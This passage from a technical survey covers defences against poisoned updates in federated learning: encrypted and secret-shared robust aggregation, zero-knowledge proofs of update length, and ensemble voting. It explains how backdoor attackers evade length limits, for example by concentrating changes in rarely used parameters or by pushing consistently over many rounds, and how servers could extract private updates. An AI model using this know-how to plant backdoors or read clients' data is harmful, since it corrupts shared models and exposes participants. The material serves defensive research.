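The timings above give a rough idea of the computing time needed. SABLE's CIFAR-10 model has 712,854 parameters, which would fill 88 ciphertexts with 8,192 slots each. If refreshing one ciphertext takes 24 seconds, refreshing them all takes about 35 minutes. Doing this after each of 2,000 training steps would take 49 days, before counting any work on the gradients. With 64 ciphertexts refreshed in parallel, it would still take about 27 hours. Faster hardware would reduce these times, but larger models would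 need far more ciphertexts.

*Privacy-Preserving CNN Training with Transfer Learning* uses transfer learning to avoid most of this work. The data's owner runs each example through a public, already trained network and encrypts only the resulting representation, so the server trains only a small final part of the model. A last layer with 512 inputs and 10 outputs has 5,120 weights, which fit in one ciphertext. Refreshing that ciphertext 2,000 times would take about 13 hours at the same speed, and training one layer may need far fewer steps.

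Checking the encrypted examples for poison would take extra computation, and the amount depends on the check. The sphere defence compares each example's distance from its class average with a threshold once. The server can make these comparisons for 50,000 examples in under ten seconds if it packs the distances into seven ciphertexts and works at the speed of the sigmoid in the table. It must also calculate the class averages and the distances, then pack the distances. Because the labels are encrypted too, calculating each average requires dividing by a hidden number of examples.

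Spectral signatures require ranking examples by score. Comparing every pair among 5,000 examples of one class takes about 12.5 million comparisons, or roughly half an hour when packed. Ten classes take five hours, and the approximate comparison might still put examples with similar scores in the wrong order.

Activation clustering and spectral signatures also require training the network twice, which roughly doubles the total computation if both rounds run under encryption. Limiting each example's influence during training avoids the second round but adds work for every example at every step.

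## Can several parties filter updates without any of them seeing one?

A filter that runs on ciphertexts needs someone to hold the decryption key. With secret sharing, each client instead splits its update into shares for different parties. The parties compute on the shares together and reveal only agreed results, such as the distances that Krum needs. They can add shared values without exchanging messages, but distances also require multiplication, which is harder.

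### A squared distance on shares

Suppose a client splits the number 4 among three parties so that any two can recover it. In Shamir's scheme, the client picks a random line that equals 4 at x = 0, such as 4 + 3x, and gives each party the line's value at a different point. The values at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 7, 10 and 13. A second client splits the number 7 using the line 7 + 5x, so the parties get 12, 17 and 22. Real protocols work modulo a large prime, which makes a single share look uniformly random.

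Each party subtracts one of its shares from the other, which gives −5, −7 and −9. These values lie on the line −3 − 2x, so they are valid shares of the difference, −3. If each party then squares its value, the results are 25, 49 and 81, which lie on the curve

9 + 12x + 4x²

At x = 0 this equals 9, the squared distance between 4 and 7. Determining a parabola takes three points, rather than the two needed for a line, so all three parties now have to contribute. In general, hiding a value from T colluding parties takes a polynomial of degree T, which T + 1 shares determine. One multiplication doubles the degree, so recovering the result takes 2T + 1 shares. Further multiplications would raise that number again unless the parties exchange messages to reduce the degree.

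Two servers cannot supply three points, so they use additive shares, which sum to the secret. Suppose the servers hold 8 and −11 as shares of the difference −3. If each squares its own share, the results, 64 and 121, add up to 185 instead of 9. The sum leaves out the cross term 2 × 8 × (−11), which neither server can compute alone because each knows only its own share.

The usual solution is to prepare shares of a random number a and of its square beforehand. If a is 10, the servers might hold 6 and 4 as shares of a, and 70 and 30 as shares of a². They announce 8 − 6 = 2 and −11 − 4 = −15, which add up to e = −13. This is the difference minus a, so it reveals nothing to anyone who doesn't know a. The square is then

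d² = (e + a)² = e² + 2ea + a²

Since both servers know e, each can compute its part alone. One gets 169 − 156 + 70 = 83 and the other gets −104 + 30 = −74, and the total is 9. To multiply two different numbers, the servers need shares of a, b and ab, known as a Beaver triple. Each multiplication uses up a new triple, and computing the distance between two updates with a million entries takes a million multiplications.

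### Two servers

*Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2020) uses this calculation in a robust aggregation protocol. Each client splits its update into two shares and sends one to each of two servers. The servers jointly compute the squared distance between every pair of updates, but only the second server learns the results. It applies Krum or another distance-based rule to them to choose a weight for each update, then sends the first server shares of those weights. The first server learns only the weighted sum of the updates, which it uses to update the model.

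The protocol gives exactly the same result as applying the rule to unprotected updates, so it can tolerate up to half of the clients being malicious if the rule can. Clients upload at most twice as much data as they would without protection. They never contact each other, so one dropping out doesn't disrupt the others.

*ELSA* (Rathee, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses two servers for a simpler test that doesn't compare clients. The servers discard any update whose length exceeds a limit. They also have to limit each entry separately, because under modular arithmetic a client could send a huge update that appears to have zero length. Modulo 100, for example, an entry of 10 has a square of 100, which wraps round to 0. ELSA prevents this by having clients share each entry as a fixed number of bits.

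ELSA also keeps updates private if one of its two servers cheats, even if that server colludes with malicious clients. Each client supplies the random numbers that the servers will use to process its update, so it can predict most of the messages they should exchange. It sends them a short digest of those messages, and an honest server can compare the digest with what the other server sent. This adds 7–25% to the running time. A cheating server can still falsify the total or let bad updates through.

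In ELSA, the clients also generate the triples, and the servers check them. This makes ELSA up to 305 times faster than RoFL, a single-server design based on zero-knowledge proofs. ELSA's limit on update length stops the crude form of model replacement, but not an attacker who stays within it.

### One server, with shares held by clients

If there is only one server, the clients can hold the shares for each other. *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (So, Güler and Avestimehr, 2020) describes a protocol of this kind, called BREA. Each client rounds its update to whole numbers and sends a Shamir share of it to every other client. The clients compute squared distances on the shares, as in the three-party example, and send the results to the server. The server recovers the true distances and uses Multi-Krum to select m clients. The clients then add up their shares of the selected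 updates, and the server recovers the sum.

Malicious clients could interfere by handing out inconsistent shares or returning false results. To prevent the first, each client publishes commitments, which fix the coefficients of its polynomial without revealing them, so that the others can check their shares. Error correction deals with the second. Correct results all lie on one polynomial, so with enough extra points the server can identify the false ones. With A malicious clients, D dropouts and protection against T colluding clients, BREA needs

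N ≥ 2A + 1 + max(m + 2, D + 2T)

clients. In the experiments, 12 of 40 clients were malicious. With no dropouts, that leaves room to protect against at most 7 colluders.

BREA's main drawback is its communication cost, since each client sends a share as long as its whole update to every other client. Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and Caire (2025), in *ByzSecAgg*, reduce this by cutting the update into K pieces and hiding all of them in one polynomial, so each share is only 1/K as long. Squaring such a polynomial would mix the pieces up. Their solution is for each client to share a second polynomial with the pieces in reverse order. With two pieces, a and b, the product is

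(a + bx)(b + ax) = ab + (a² + b²)x + abx²

and the coefficient of x is the squared length. The real polynomials also contain random terms of higher degree, which don't affect this coefficient. The clients add noise to the other coefficients so that the server learns only the distance. BREA doesn't have this protection.

Suppose 40 clients train a model with a million parameters, and 8 of them are malicious and 4 may collude. By Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues' formulas, each client sends about 40 million numbers in BREA and 10 million in ByzSecAgg when updates are cut into eight pieces. The commitments for all the clients total 160 million numbers in BREA and 1,520 in ByzSecAgg. But cutting updates into more pieces means ByzSecAgg can tolerate fewer malicious or colluding clients. With 12 malicious clients and 7 colluders, it can't divide the updates at all.

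*RFLPA* (Mai, Yan and Pang, 2024) avoids comparing every pair of clients by using FLTrust's rule, which compares each update with the server's own. Clients rescale their updates to the length of the server's update, and the server checks that none is longer. RFLPA also packs many entries into each polynomial. Without further processing, this would reveal to the server the products of individual entries or small groups of entries, which it could divide by its own update to work out the client's. The clients therefore reshare the partial results among themselves and add them up, and the server receives one similarity per client.

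RFLPA reduces communication and computation by more than 75% compared with BREA. Clients send everything through the server, encrypted and signed. RFLPA uses FLTrust's rule, which can cope with a malicious majority of clients. But RFLPA can't cope if those clients also return false results, because its error correction fails when half the results are wrong.

| Design | What a server learns besides the total | Malicious clients tolerated | What each client sends |
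|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | All pairwise distances | Fewer than half | Up to twice its update |
| ELSA | Which updates are too long | No fixed limit, but each update's length is capped | One message to each server |
| BREA | All pairwise distances | 12 of 40 in tests | About N times its update |
| ByzSecAgg | All pairwise distances | Fewer with more pieces or colluders | About 2N/K times its update |
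| RFLPA | Each update's similarity to the server's | Fewer than half if they falsify results | An amount that grows with parameters plus clients |

### What distances tell a curious server

He and colleagues argue that the distances reveal little. Two updates may be far apart because they differ slightly in every entry or greatly in just one, and the distance doesn't show which. The argument is reasonable for updates with millions of entries, as long as the server knows nothing else. The pairwise distances together determine the shape of the group of updates but not its position or direction. But they also show which clients have similar updates, so a server might work out which hospitals treat the same kinds of patients.

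The server can learn much more if it controls some clients. Suppose an honest client's update is (4, 7) and two fake clients send (0, 0) and (1, 0). The squared distances from the honest update are 65 and 58. For any vector v,

‖g‖² − ‖g − v‖² = 2⟨g, v⟩ − ‖v‖²

so the difference of 7 equals twice the first entry minus 1, and the first entry must be 4. Each extra fake client lets the server measure every honest update in another direction. Krum may well reject the fake updates, but by then the server has seen the distances.

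This could be a serious leak for language models, since the words a client used leave nonzero entries in the embedding gradient. A fake client could send a vector that is nonzero only in the row for the name of a disease. The distances would then show which clients' text contained that name, if the model has a separate input embedding. Testing a few words takes only a few fake clients, but reconstructing a whole update would take about as many as the model has parameters.

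So and colleagues explicitly exclude collusion between the server and clients. He and colleagues say their protocol tolerates such collusion, but their privacy proof allows the second server to learn anything the distances imply. They also assume that the servers have no incentive to collude with clients, perhaps because the servers would face a large penalty if caught.

RFLPA's similarities are open to a related attack because the server supplies its own update as the reference. If the server set all but one entry of that update to zero, the similarity would reveal the same entry of each client's rescaled update. Clients could detect such an artificial reference if they looked at it.

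### Non-IID data and smaller leaks

BREA and ByzSecAgg both use Multi-Krum, which can mistake an unusual honest client for an attacker. In *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Egger and Bitar add a step called nearest-neighbour mixing. With n clients, at most b of them malicious, the server replaces each update with the sum of the n − b updates closest to it, counting the update itself, and then runs Krum or Multi-Krum on these sums. Mixing brings the honest updates closer together. It also removes the earlier objection that Krum's output exposes one client's update, because the output now combines many clients' updates.

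Egger and Bitar tested the method on handwritten digits with 40 clients, 10 of them malicious, and very different data on each client. The table shows the best accuracy in each run, in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Attack | Multi-Krum | Multi-Krum with mixing | Krum | Krum with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shifts within the normal spread | 86.1 | 86.9 | 74.0 | 86.9 |
| Updates pointing against the honest average | 45.5 | 60.0 | 23.5 | 52.2 |
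| Reversed signs | 52.8 | 61.1 | 45.5 | 61.5 |
| Flipped labels | 87.1 | 89.3 | 62.1 | 89.7 |

Mixing helped against every attack, but 60% accuracy on handwritten digits is still poor. The protocol also reveals more distances than BREA, because the server sees the distances between the mixed updates as well as those between the original updates. Each client's communication grows with the square of the number of clients, while in BREA it grows linearly.

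Clients can reduce this overhead by sending a rough estimate of the gradient. They measure how the loss changes when the model moves a little way in a few random directions, and share only those measurements. The digit classifier needed 64 numbers per update instead of 7,840, with similar accuracy. For fine-tuning RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, five numbers per round were enough.

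The server has to obtain the mixed updates without telling the clients who their neighbours are, so it uses private information retrieval, which fetches data without revealing which items were fetched. The clients also add masks that they all know, so the server can't read the mixed updates. If even one client gave the server these masks, the server would have n sums built from n unknown updates and would know which updates were in each sum. If the sums differed enough, it could solve for every client's update. The protocol assumes that no client colludes with the server in this way.

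Some designs reveal less. ByITFL, which Egger and Bitar describe, runs FLTrust's rule with stronger privacy guarantees, but it needs more communication and a public dataset for the server. In *TIERSECAGG* (Joo, Hong and Shin, 2026), each device sends only the sign of each entry in its update, +1 or −1, and the majority decides which way each parameter moves. A malicious device therefore has one vote per parameter, however large its update.

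A protocol that revealed the sum of the votes would give away too much, since a total of +3 from three devices shows that all three voted +1. TIERSECAGG computes the majority on shares, using a polynomial. For three votes with the sum s, a suitable one is

majority = s(13 − s²) / 12

which equals 1 when s is 1 or 3, and −1 when s is −1 or −3. Nearby "edge" servers collect the votes from groups of devices and learn only each group's majority. They pass it on to a central cloud server in masked form, and the cloud learns the weighted total over all the groups. Sign votes discard the size of each change, so they don't provide the distances that Krum needs.

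### Shrinking the updates before comparing them

Comparing hidden updates in full can be very slow. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) report in *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* that one round of a private version of FLAME took over four hours of server time with 32 clients and an 11-million-parameter model. Their two-server framework, ABBR, first compresses the updates with a random projection, as RandEigen does for unencrypted gradients.

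Both servers generate the same matrix of random +1s and −1s. Because the matrix isn't secret, each server can apply it to its own shares using only addition and subtraction. For 32 clients, this reduces 11 million entries to 2,332 and, after rescaling, should keep most squared distances within about 10% of their true values. The servers filter the compressed updates, then add up the full versions of those that pass.

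The table adds together the setup, which the servers can do beforehand, and the calculation itself for one round of Multi-Krum with 32 clients.

| Parameters | Time without ABBR | Time with ABBR | Traffic without ABBR | Traffic with ABBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 266,000 | 8 minutes | 20 seconds | 382 GB | 3.5 GB |
| 2.8 million | 64 minutes | 46 seconds | 4,011 GB | 3.5 GB |
| 11 million | 4.1 hours | 2.2 minutes | 16,141 GB | 3.7 GB |

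With 128 clients and the largest model, ABBR took about 15 minutes, while the uncompressed version hadn't finished after more than eight hours. Zhang and colleagues found that ABBR resisted attacks almost as well as the uncompressed rules. The projection can make a malicious update look closer to the honest ones than it is, so ABBR also scales any accepted update longer than the median down to the length of the shortest one, measuring lengths after compression.

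The servers must keep the matrix secret until all the clients have sent their updates. Reducing 11 million dimensions to 2,332 erases almost every direction, so an attacker who knew the matrix could hide a large poisoned change in an erased direction, and the distances and lengths would still look normal. ABBR assumes that the servers follow the protocol and keep their data to themselves, which rules out a server passing the matrix to a malicious client.

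### Joint training by vote

When several owners secret-share their training examples among servers, the servers could run a data filter on the shares. *SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022) needs less computation and never combines the datasets into one training set. Each owner holds back some examples for validation, trains its own model on the others, and secret-shares the model and the validation examples with the servers. The servers measure each model's accuracy on the combined validation examples, exclude models below a threshold, and classify new inputs by a majority vote of the rest.

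The vote provides most of the protection against backdoors, since a model with a backdoor can pass the accuracy test. In one experiment, 20 owners trained a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. With ordinary joint training, a single poisoned owner could plant a backdoor that worked every time. With SafeNet, the backdoor never worked, even with nine poisoned owners, because the other eleven outvoted them.

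For each prediction, SafeNet can certify how many poisoned owners it would take to change the result. If the winning class has c₁ votes and the runner-up has c₂, the prediction is safe against

t = ⌈(c₁ − c₂) / 2⌉ − 1

poisoned owners, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 14 votes to 6, t is 3, since changing three votes still leaves 11 to 9. The certificate holds whatever the attackers do to their own models. It says nothing about whether the prediction is right, and a close vote gives little or no protection.

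A backdoor and two targeted attacks succeeded every time against ordinary joint training on clothing images from ten owners, one of whom supplied poisoned data. SafeNet reduced the success rate to zero for the backdoor and for the targeted attack on images that are easy to classify. The targeted attack on images that the models were unsure about still worked 32% of the time.

SafeNet was also faster to train, because the owners trained models on their own unencrypted data. With four servers, one of which could be malicious, ten passes through the data would have taken almost four hours with ordinary joint training, compared with about six minutes for SafeNet. But each prediction took longer, 26 milliseconds instead of 3.5, because the servers had to run all ten models.

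The vote works less well when each owner has little data or an unusual mix of it. On CIFAR-10, SafeNet's accuracy was 62.8%, close to the 65% from training on the combined data. But only 51.9% of predictions were both correct and certified against one poisoned owner out of ten, and 39.8% against two. If only one hospital in a group treats a certain disease, the others' models may outvote the only one that recognises it. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest checking the ensemble's accuracy first and returning to ordinary joint training if it is too low, which would give up the protection against poisoning. UTrace keeps a joint model but can respond only after a wrong prediction.

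### Who would run the second server?

In all the two-server designs, the servers could add their shares together and read every update. This might leave no trace, and it could happen after training. If both servers keep their shares, someone who later breaks into both can combine them. Running the two servers in separate accounts at the same cloud company would therefore offer little protection against that company.

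Separate organisations do run systems of this kind. Rathee and colleagues' examples include Firefox's collection of usage statistics and the analysis of COVID-19 exposure notifications. But robust training requires more of the second organisation, which has to take part in every round and exchange gigabytes of data even with ABBR. *Fault Tolerant and Malicious Secure Federated Learning* argues that non-colluding aggregators may be unrealistic in most use cases.

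The non-collusion assumption is easier to accept for a small group of hospitals or banks, which can choose the server operators together and sign contracts with them. Joo and colleagues say that non-collusion in their own design, TIERSECAGG, is easiest to justify when different organisations run the edge servers and the cloud. If some edge servers do collude with the cloud, TIERSECAGG's protection is limited to the remaining honest ones.

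Single-server designs need no second operator but rely on the clients not to collude. Guo and Polychroniadou (2025) warn that a large pool of participants is likely to include adversarial clients. A company that trains on its users' phones could also create fake clients, since it usually controls who can join. If BREA protects 40 clients against 7 colluders, a server that adds 8 fake clients to the group has enough shares to read every update.

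## Can a client prove that a hidden update is acceptable?

Designs that filter secret-shared updates rely on a second server, or on clients that won't collude with the first server. A client can avoid this reliance by proving that its update obeys a rule, such as a maximum length, without revealing the update. The server checks the proofs and adds up only the updates whose proofs are valid.

A client can only prove things about its own update and public information. This rules out Krum and the median, which depend on other clients' hidden updates. Most systems that use such proofs limit the length of each update, which stops the crude form of model replacement.

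### Committing to an update

The client starts by publishing a commitment, which fixes a value without revealing it. A Pedersen commitment to a number v is

C = G^v · H^r

where G and H are public and r is a random number that the client keeps secret. As a small example, let G be 2 and H be 3, and do the multiplication modulo 23. A client that commits to 4 with r = 2 publishes 16 × 9 = 144, which is 6 modulo 23. A client that commits to 7 with r = 3 publishes 128 × 27 = 3,456, which is also 6. Someone who sees the 6 therefore can't tell which value it hides.

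A client that knew both pairs could commit to 4 and later pretend that it had committed to 7. To find a second pair, it would have to work out which power of G equals H. Here that power is 8, because 2⁸ is 256, which is 3 modulo 23. Trial and error finds it quickly in this small example, but not in the groups that real systems use, which have around 2²⁵² elements.

Multiplying commitments adds the values inside them. A commitment to 2 with r = 1 is 4 × 3 = 12. Multiplying this by the earlier 6 gives 72, or 3 modulo 23, which is the commitment to 6 with r = 3. A client can also commit to a whole update x with d entries at once:

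C = G_1^x_1 · G_2^x_2 · … · G_d^x_d · H^r

The result is a single group element, 32 bytes long in a typical system, whatever the size of the model.

The client then sends its masked or encrypted update with two zero-knowledge proofs, which convince the server that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The first proof shows that the committed update obeys the rule, and the second shows that the hidden update matches the committed one. Without the second proof, a client could commit to a harmless vector and send a poisoned one.

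### Proving that an update is short

A range proof shows that a committed number lies between two limits. One method uses binary digits. To prove that a number is between 0 and 15, the client commits to four digits and proves that each digit b satisfies b(b − 1) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1. It also proves that the digits, multiplied by 8, 4, 2 and 1, add up to the number, as in 13 = 8 + 4 + 0 + 1. The largest possible sum is 15, so four digits cannot represent a number such as 17.

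Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025), in *Armadillo*, describe a method for whole vectors that relies on a theorem about squares. Every whole number from 0 upwards is the sum of four squares, and no negative number is. To prove that an update x, rounded to whole numbers, is no longer than B, the client finds four numbers such that

‖x‖² + a_1² + a_2² + a_3² + a_4² = B²

Suppose the update is (3, −4, 2) and B is 6. The squared length is 29, which is 7 less than B² = 36, and 7 = 2² + 1² + 1² + 1². The client appends 2, 1, 1 and 1 to the update to get v = (3, −4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1) and proves that ⟨v, v⟩ = 36. If the update were (6, 1, 0), its squared length would be 37, so the client would need four squares that add up to −1, which is impossible.

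Proofs of inner products can be short. In Bulletproofs, the proof system that Armadillo uses, the client repeatedly folds the vectors in half, using a random number to combine the two halves and sending two group elements each time. A vector with 16,384 entries takes 14 folds, so this part of the proof contains 28 group elements, or about 900 bytes. The random numbers come from a hash of everything sent so far, so the client can't choose them to its advantage. The client also adds random masks to the vectors, because folding alone would leak information.

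However, as in ELSA, a client could cheat by exploiting modular arithmetic. For example, 10² = 100, which equals −1 modulo 101. A client with the update (6, 1, 0) could use a_1 = 10 and get 37 + 100 = 137, which is 36 modulo 101. So the client must also prove that every entry of v is too small for the sum to wrap round.

A looser test is enough to rule out wrapping. The server picks 128 random combinations of the entries, adding some, subtracting others and skipping the rest. The client reveals the results with random masks added, and the server checks that they are small. If one entry is far too large, each combination has at least an even chance of exposing it, so the probability that all 128 miss it is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. For a vector of 16,384 entries, the test may let through values about 450,000 times larger than those it is sure to accept. This is too loose to limit updates, but it rules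 out wrapping when the modulus has 253 bits.

The client can prove a limit on each entry as well as on the total length, but the proof then needs extra squares for every entry. For an update of about 16,000 entries, Ma and colleagues measured 2.1 seconds for the proof of total length and 5.8 seconds for the proof about individual entries.

### From Prio to Armadillo

Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh developed an early system of this kind, *Prio* (2017), for collecting statistics. Each client splits its data, and a proof that the data are valid, into shares for two or more servers. The servers do the additions in the validity check on their own shares. For the multiplications, the client supplies shares of polynomials that encode the inputs and results, and the servers test them at a random point. In *EIFFeL* (2021), Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues explain that Prio keeps the data private if at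 least one server is honest, but its check is reliable only if all of them are.

Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) returned to a single server in *RoFL* because they thought it hard to find servers that can be trusted not to collude. Their clients use ordinary secure aggregation and attach range proofs to commitments. According to Ma and colleagues, a RoFL server has to abort the round when it detects a cheating client, so one client can halt training by cheating repeatedly. If one phone in 1,000 is malicious and the server picks 1,000 phones at random for each round, about 63% of rounds will include at least one malicious phone.

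EIFFeL removes a cheating client and continues. Each client splits its update and a Prio-style proof among the other clients, who check the proof together. Any m + 1 clients hold enough shares to check it, where m is the number of malicious clients the system expects. The extra shares let the server correct false answers if fewer than about a third of the clients are malicious. With 100 clients, 10% of them poisoned, each round of training on handwritten digits took 2.4 seconds, and the model was as accurate as one trained without poisoning.

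EIFFeL can enforce any rule expressible as additions and multiplications with public parameters, so it isn't limited to checking an update's length. But each client's work grows with the square of the number of clients, so going from 100 clients to 1,000 would multiply it by 100.

Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023) presented two versions of another system, *ACORN*. ACORN-detect aborts when it finds a cheater, while ACORN-robust removes cheaters through a series of exchanges between the server and the clients. Ma and colleagues found that a round of ACORN-detect could fail even if everyone was honest, because a client might lose its connection after sending its update but before helping to verify the masks. Their fix adds a round of communication.

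Armadillo removes cheaters in three rounds, however many clients take part. Each client encrypts its update x with a short secret key s:

y = A s + e + Δx

Here A is a public matrix, e is a vector of random errors, and Δ is a constant large enough for the server to round the errors away after decryption. The server can decrypt the sum of several ciphertexts with the sum of their keys. For example, if we leave out e and Δ and A is the column (3, 5), a client with key 2 and update (4, 1) sends (10, 11), and one with key 6 and update (7, 3) sends (25, 33). The total is (35, 44). If the server learns that the keys add up to 8, it subtracts (24, 40) and gets (11, 4), the sum of the updates. In the real scheme, the errors prevent anyone from solving the equations for the keys.

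A key has 256 numbers regardless of the size of the model, so the clients only need to share something short. They split their keys among a committee of about 512 clients, and the protocol runs as follows:

1. Every client sends its encrypted update, commitments, proofs and key shares. The server drops clients whose proofs fail.
2. Committee members check their shares against the commitments and report any that don't match. Each report includes evidence that the server can verify, so a malicious member can't frame an honest client.
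3. The server announces which clients remain. Each member adds up its shares for those clients, and the server combines the totals to recover the sum of the keys, correcting any false answers.

The table is based on Ma and colleagues' comparison. It uses d for the number of entries in an update, n for the number of clients and C for the size of the committee.

| System | What a client can prove | Rounds | Growth of a client's computation | If a client cheats |
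|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | Limits on length and on each entry | 6 | d log n | The round aborts |
| EIFFeL | Any arithmetic rule with public parameters | 4 | dn² | The server removes it |
| ACORN-detect | Limits on length and on each entry | 7 | d log n | The round aborts |
| ACORN-robust | Limits on length and on each entry | 6 + a term in log n | d log n + log² n | The server removes it |
| Armadillo | Limits on length and on each entry | 3 | d + C (n + C for committee work) | The server removes it |

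Elsewhere in the same paper, Ma and colleagues group EIFFeL with the systems that abort. But Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, who designed EIFFeL, define its security goal as removing bad updates and keeping every honest one.

### What the proofs cost

An Armadillo client needs about 1.1 seconds of computing for an update with roughly 1,000 entries and 15 seconds for one with 16,000, on a single thread of a recent Apple laptop chip. This is about 1.6 times as much computation as ACORN-robust requires. ACORN-robust came without an implementation, so Ma and colleagues estimated its running time by counting its operations and timing each type.

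Armadillo is still faster overall because the server has to wait for slow phones in every round, and Armadillo has fewer rounds. Having more rounds also makes each wait longer. If the protocol can tolerate losing 10% of the clients in total, it can lose about 3.3% in each of three rounds, but only 1.1% in each of nine. In simulations with 1,000 clients, the server waited 12 seconds per round with Armadillo and 22.5 to 25.5 seconds with ACORN-robust, which needed 9 to 13 rounds. A complete aggregation took 37 to 55 seconds with Armadillo and at least 203 to 341 seconds with ACORN-robust.

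The overhead measurements assume that at most 5% of clients are malicious, although the simulations of communication rounds go up to 10%. More malicious clients require a larger committee, so every client has to encrypt and send more shares.

Model size is a bigger obstacle. Ma and colleagues designed Armadillo for small models and tested it with up to about 16,000 parameters. They consider large language models out of scope. If computing time kept growing in proportion to model size, a client with a million parameters would need around 15 minutes per round on the same chip, and probably longer on a phone. It would also upload 32 megabytes, about eight times the size of the unencrypted update.

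### How far clients must trust the server

Armadillo protects privacy only if the server is honest-but-curious. A malicious server could pair an honest client's encrypted share with the wrong commitment. A committee member would then report the mismatch, and the evidence would reveal the share. With enough shares, the server could recover the client's key and read its update. ACORN-robust has a similar weakness, because the server recovers the masks of clients it identifies as cheaters, and it could falsely accuse an honest client.

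This is weaker than the secure aggregation protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, which has a version that protects against malicious servers. Ma and colleagues explain that the usual security proof for such protocols relies on changing certain random-looking values afterwards, which isn't possible once clients have committed to them. They say RoFL and ACORN-detect claim to protect against malicious servers, but neither has a formal proof. A protocol with such a proof may still be possible.

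### What a length limit achieves

Suppose that m of n clients are malicious and every update has length at most B. Even if all the malicious updates point in the same direction, their contribution to the average satisfies

‖(1/n) Σ g_i‖ ≤ mB/n, where the sum runs over the malicious clients

If each client's update is limited to size B, 5 malicious clients in 100 can move the model by at most 0.05B per round. Without a limit, a single client can move it any distance.

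Small contributions can add up, though. If the attackers push in the same direction every time, they can move the model by B in 20 rounds and by 5B in 100. Whether they succeed depends on how strongly the honest clients push back. As a rough model, let z be the distance the model has moved in the attackers' direction, and suppose that honest training undoes a fraction c of it in each round:

z_new = z + 0.05B − cz

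The distance then levels off at 0.05B/c, where c is the fraction of the change that honest clients undo each round. It never exceeds 0.1B if they undo half, but it can reach 5B if they undo only 1%. If their data are unrelated to the backdoor, the distance keeps growing.

Lycklama and colleagues observed this difference in experiments that distinguished common inputs, which many honest clients have in their data, from rare ones. One attack on common inputs made a classifier label green cars as birds, and another made it read the digit 7 as 1. Without a limit, one client could plant either backdoor in a single round by scaling up its update. Limiting the update's length stopped this, even though the attackers knew the limit and adapted to it.

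They also tested an attacker that took part in every round, as one of 30 clients in the digit task and one of 40 in the image task. Without a limit, the backdoors worked more than 95% of the time in the digit task and more than 80% in the image task. Limits of 1.0 and 5.0, respectively, prevented them and hardly affected the model's normal accuracy.

The attacks on rare inputs targeted European-style sevens, which have a bar through the middle, and photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which don't appear in the original dataset. Limits on length were much less effective against these attacks because few honest clients had such examples, so their updates did little to correct the mistake. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024), an overview that develops attacks using fake clients against systems like RoFL, also finds that length limits work less well for data that are underrepresented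 in training. Fake clients make the problem worse because each one can send an update of length up to B.

A backdoor update can stay within the limit because the limit restricts only the update's length, not its direction. The attacker can train on a mixture of normal and backdoor examples and shorten the update after every step so that its length never exceeds B. The attacker can also concentrate the change in fewer parameters. An honest update that changes a million parameters by 0.005 each has length 5. An attacker could change 10,000 parameters ten times as much, by 0.05 each, with an update of the same length. Limiting the size of individual entries makes this harder, but the attacker can still pick parameters that honest clients rarely change, as in one of the attacks that Lycklama and colleagues tested.

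### Is a simple limit good enough?

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* that simple defences that need little computation, such as length limits, are enough for large deployments. Research on poisoning often assumes that 20% or more of the clients are malicious. For systems with millions of phones, they considered it more realistic to assume that an attacker could poison the data of at most 0.1% of clients and send arbitrary updates from at most 0.01%. At 0.01%, with a length limit of B, the attackers' average contribution is at most 0.0001B per round, 500 times less than with 5% malicious clients.

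That argument concerns attacks on the model's overall accuracy, which need a lot of influence because honest clients keep correcting the damage. It is less reassuring for backdoors that target rare inputs. The assumed rates are also open to dispute, since XFED suggests that malware could compromise 20% of the phones.

Newer attacks also exploit the way small changes accumulate. Ma and colleagues accept that sophisticated attacks can evade limits on update length, and they call these limits a "first line of defense". One of their examples is a 2024 attack by Xie, Fang and Gong, in which malicious clients push in a consistent direction over many rounds so that their updates don't cancel out.

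A limit on update length is probably good protection against someone trying to ruin a phone keyboard model with millions of users. It protects a group of ten hospitals less well, because one malicious hospital is 10% of the group and can contribute 0.1B per round. If only one or two of the other hospitals treat a certain rare disease, there is also little honest data to correct a backdoor that affects it.

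### Stricter rules

A client can also prove that its update points in roughly the right direction. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has clients prove limits on their updates' length, individual entries and cosine similarity. The proofs rely on lattice problems, which quantum computers are not expected to solve. A quantum computer could, however, forge proofs based on Pedersen commitments by working out which power of G equals H.

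A direction check needs a reference that clients can use in their proofs. If the reference is public, an attacker can calculate how far its update may deviate and still pass. The check then limits the possible attacks but does not detect an attacker who stays within the limit.

A proof also guarantees only the statement it covers. *ZKP-FedEval* (Commey, Appiah and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which clients prove that the global model's loss on their data is below a threshold. Generating a proof took less than half a second for a model that recognises handwritten digits. But the implemented proof covers only the comparison with the threshold, not the calculation of the loss, so a malicious client could invent a low loss and still produce a valid proof. To prevent this, the proof would have to cover every operation in the network, which takes far more computation.

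### Proving that the training was correct

The most ambitious option is to prove the entire training process. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) built a system for this called Kaizen. The client commits to its dataset and its starting model, then proves that each new model follows from the previous one by a correct gradient step:

w_t+1 = w_t − η ∇L(w_t; D_t)

where D_t is a batch from the committed dataset. Kaizen merges the proofs for successive steps, so the final proof doesn't get longer as training continues. For an image classifier with 10 million parameters and batches of 16 images, the proof was 1.63 megabytes and took 130 milliseconds to check. Producing it took about 15 minutes per step. A client that took 100 steps between rounds would therefore need about 25 hours, which is far too long for a phone and awkward even for a hospital. Protected hardware could instead vouch that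 a client ran the right program.

A proof of training stops a client from inventing an update, but a client can produce a valid proof from any dataset. If a client labels pictures of cats as dogs, or adds a backdoor trigger to its images, and then trains on them correctly, the proof is still valid.

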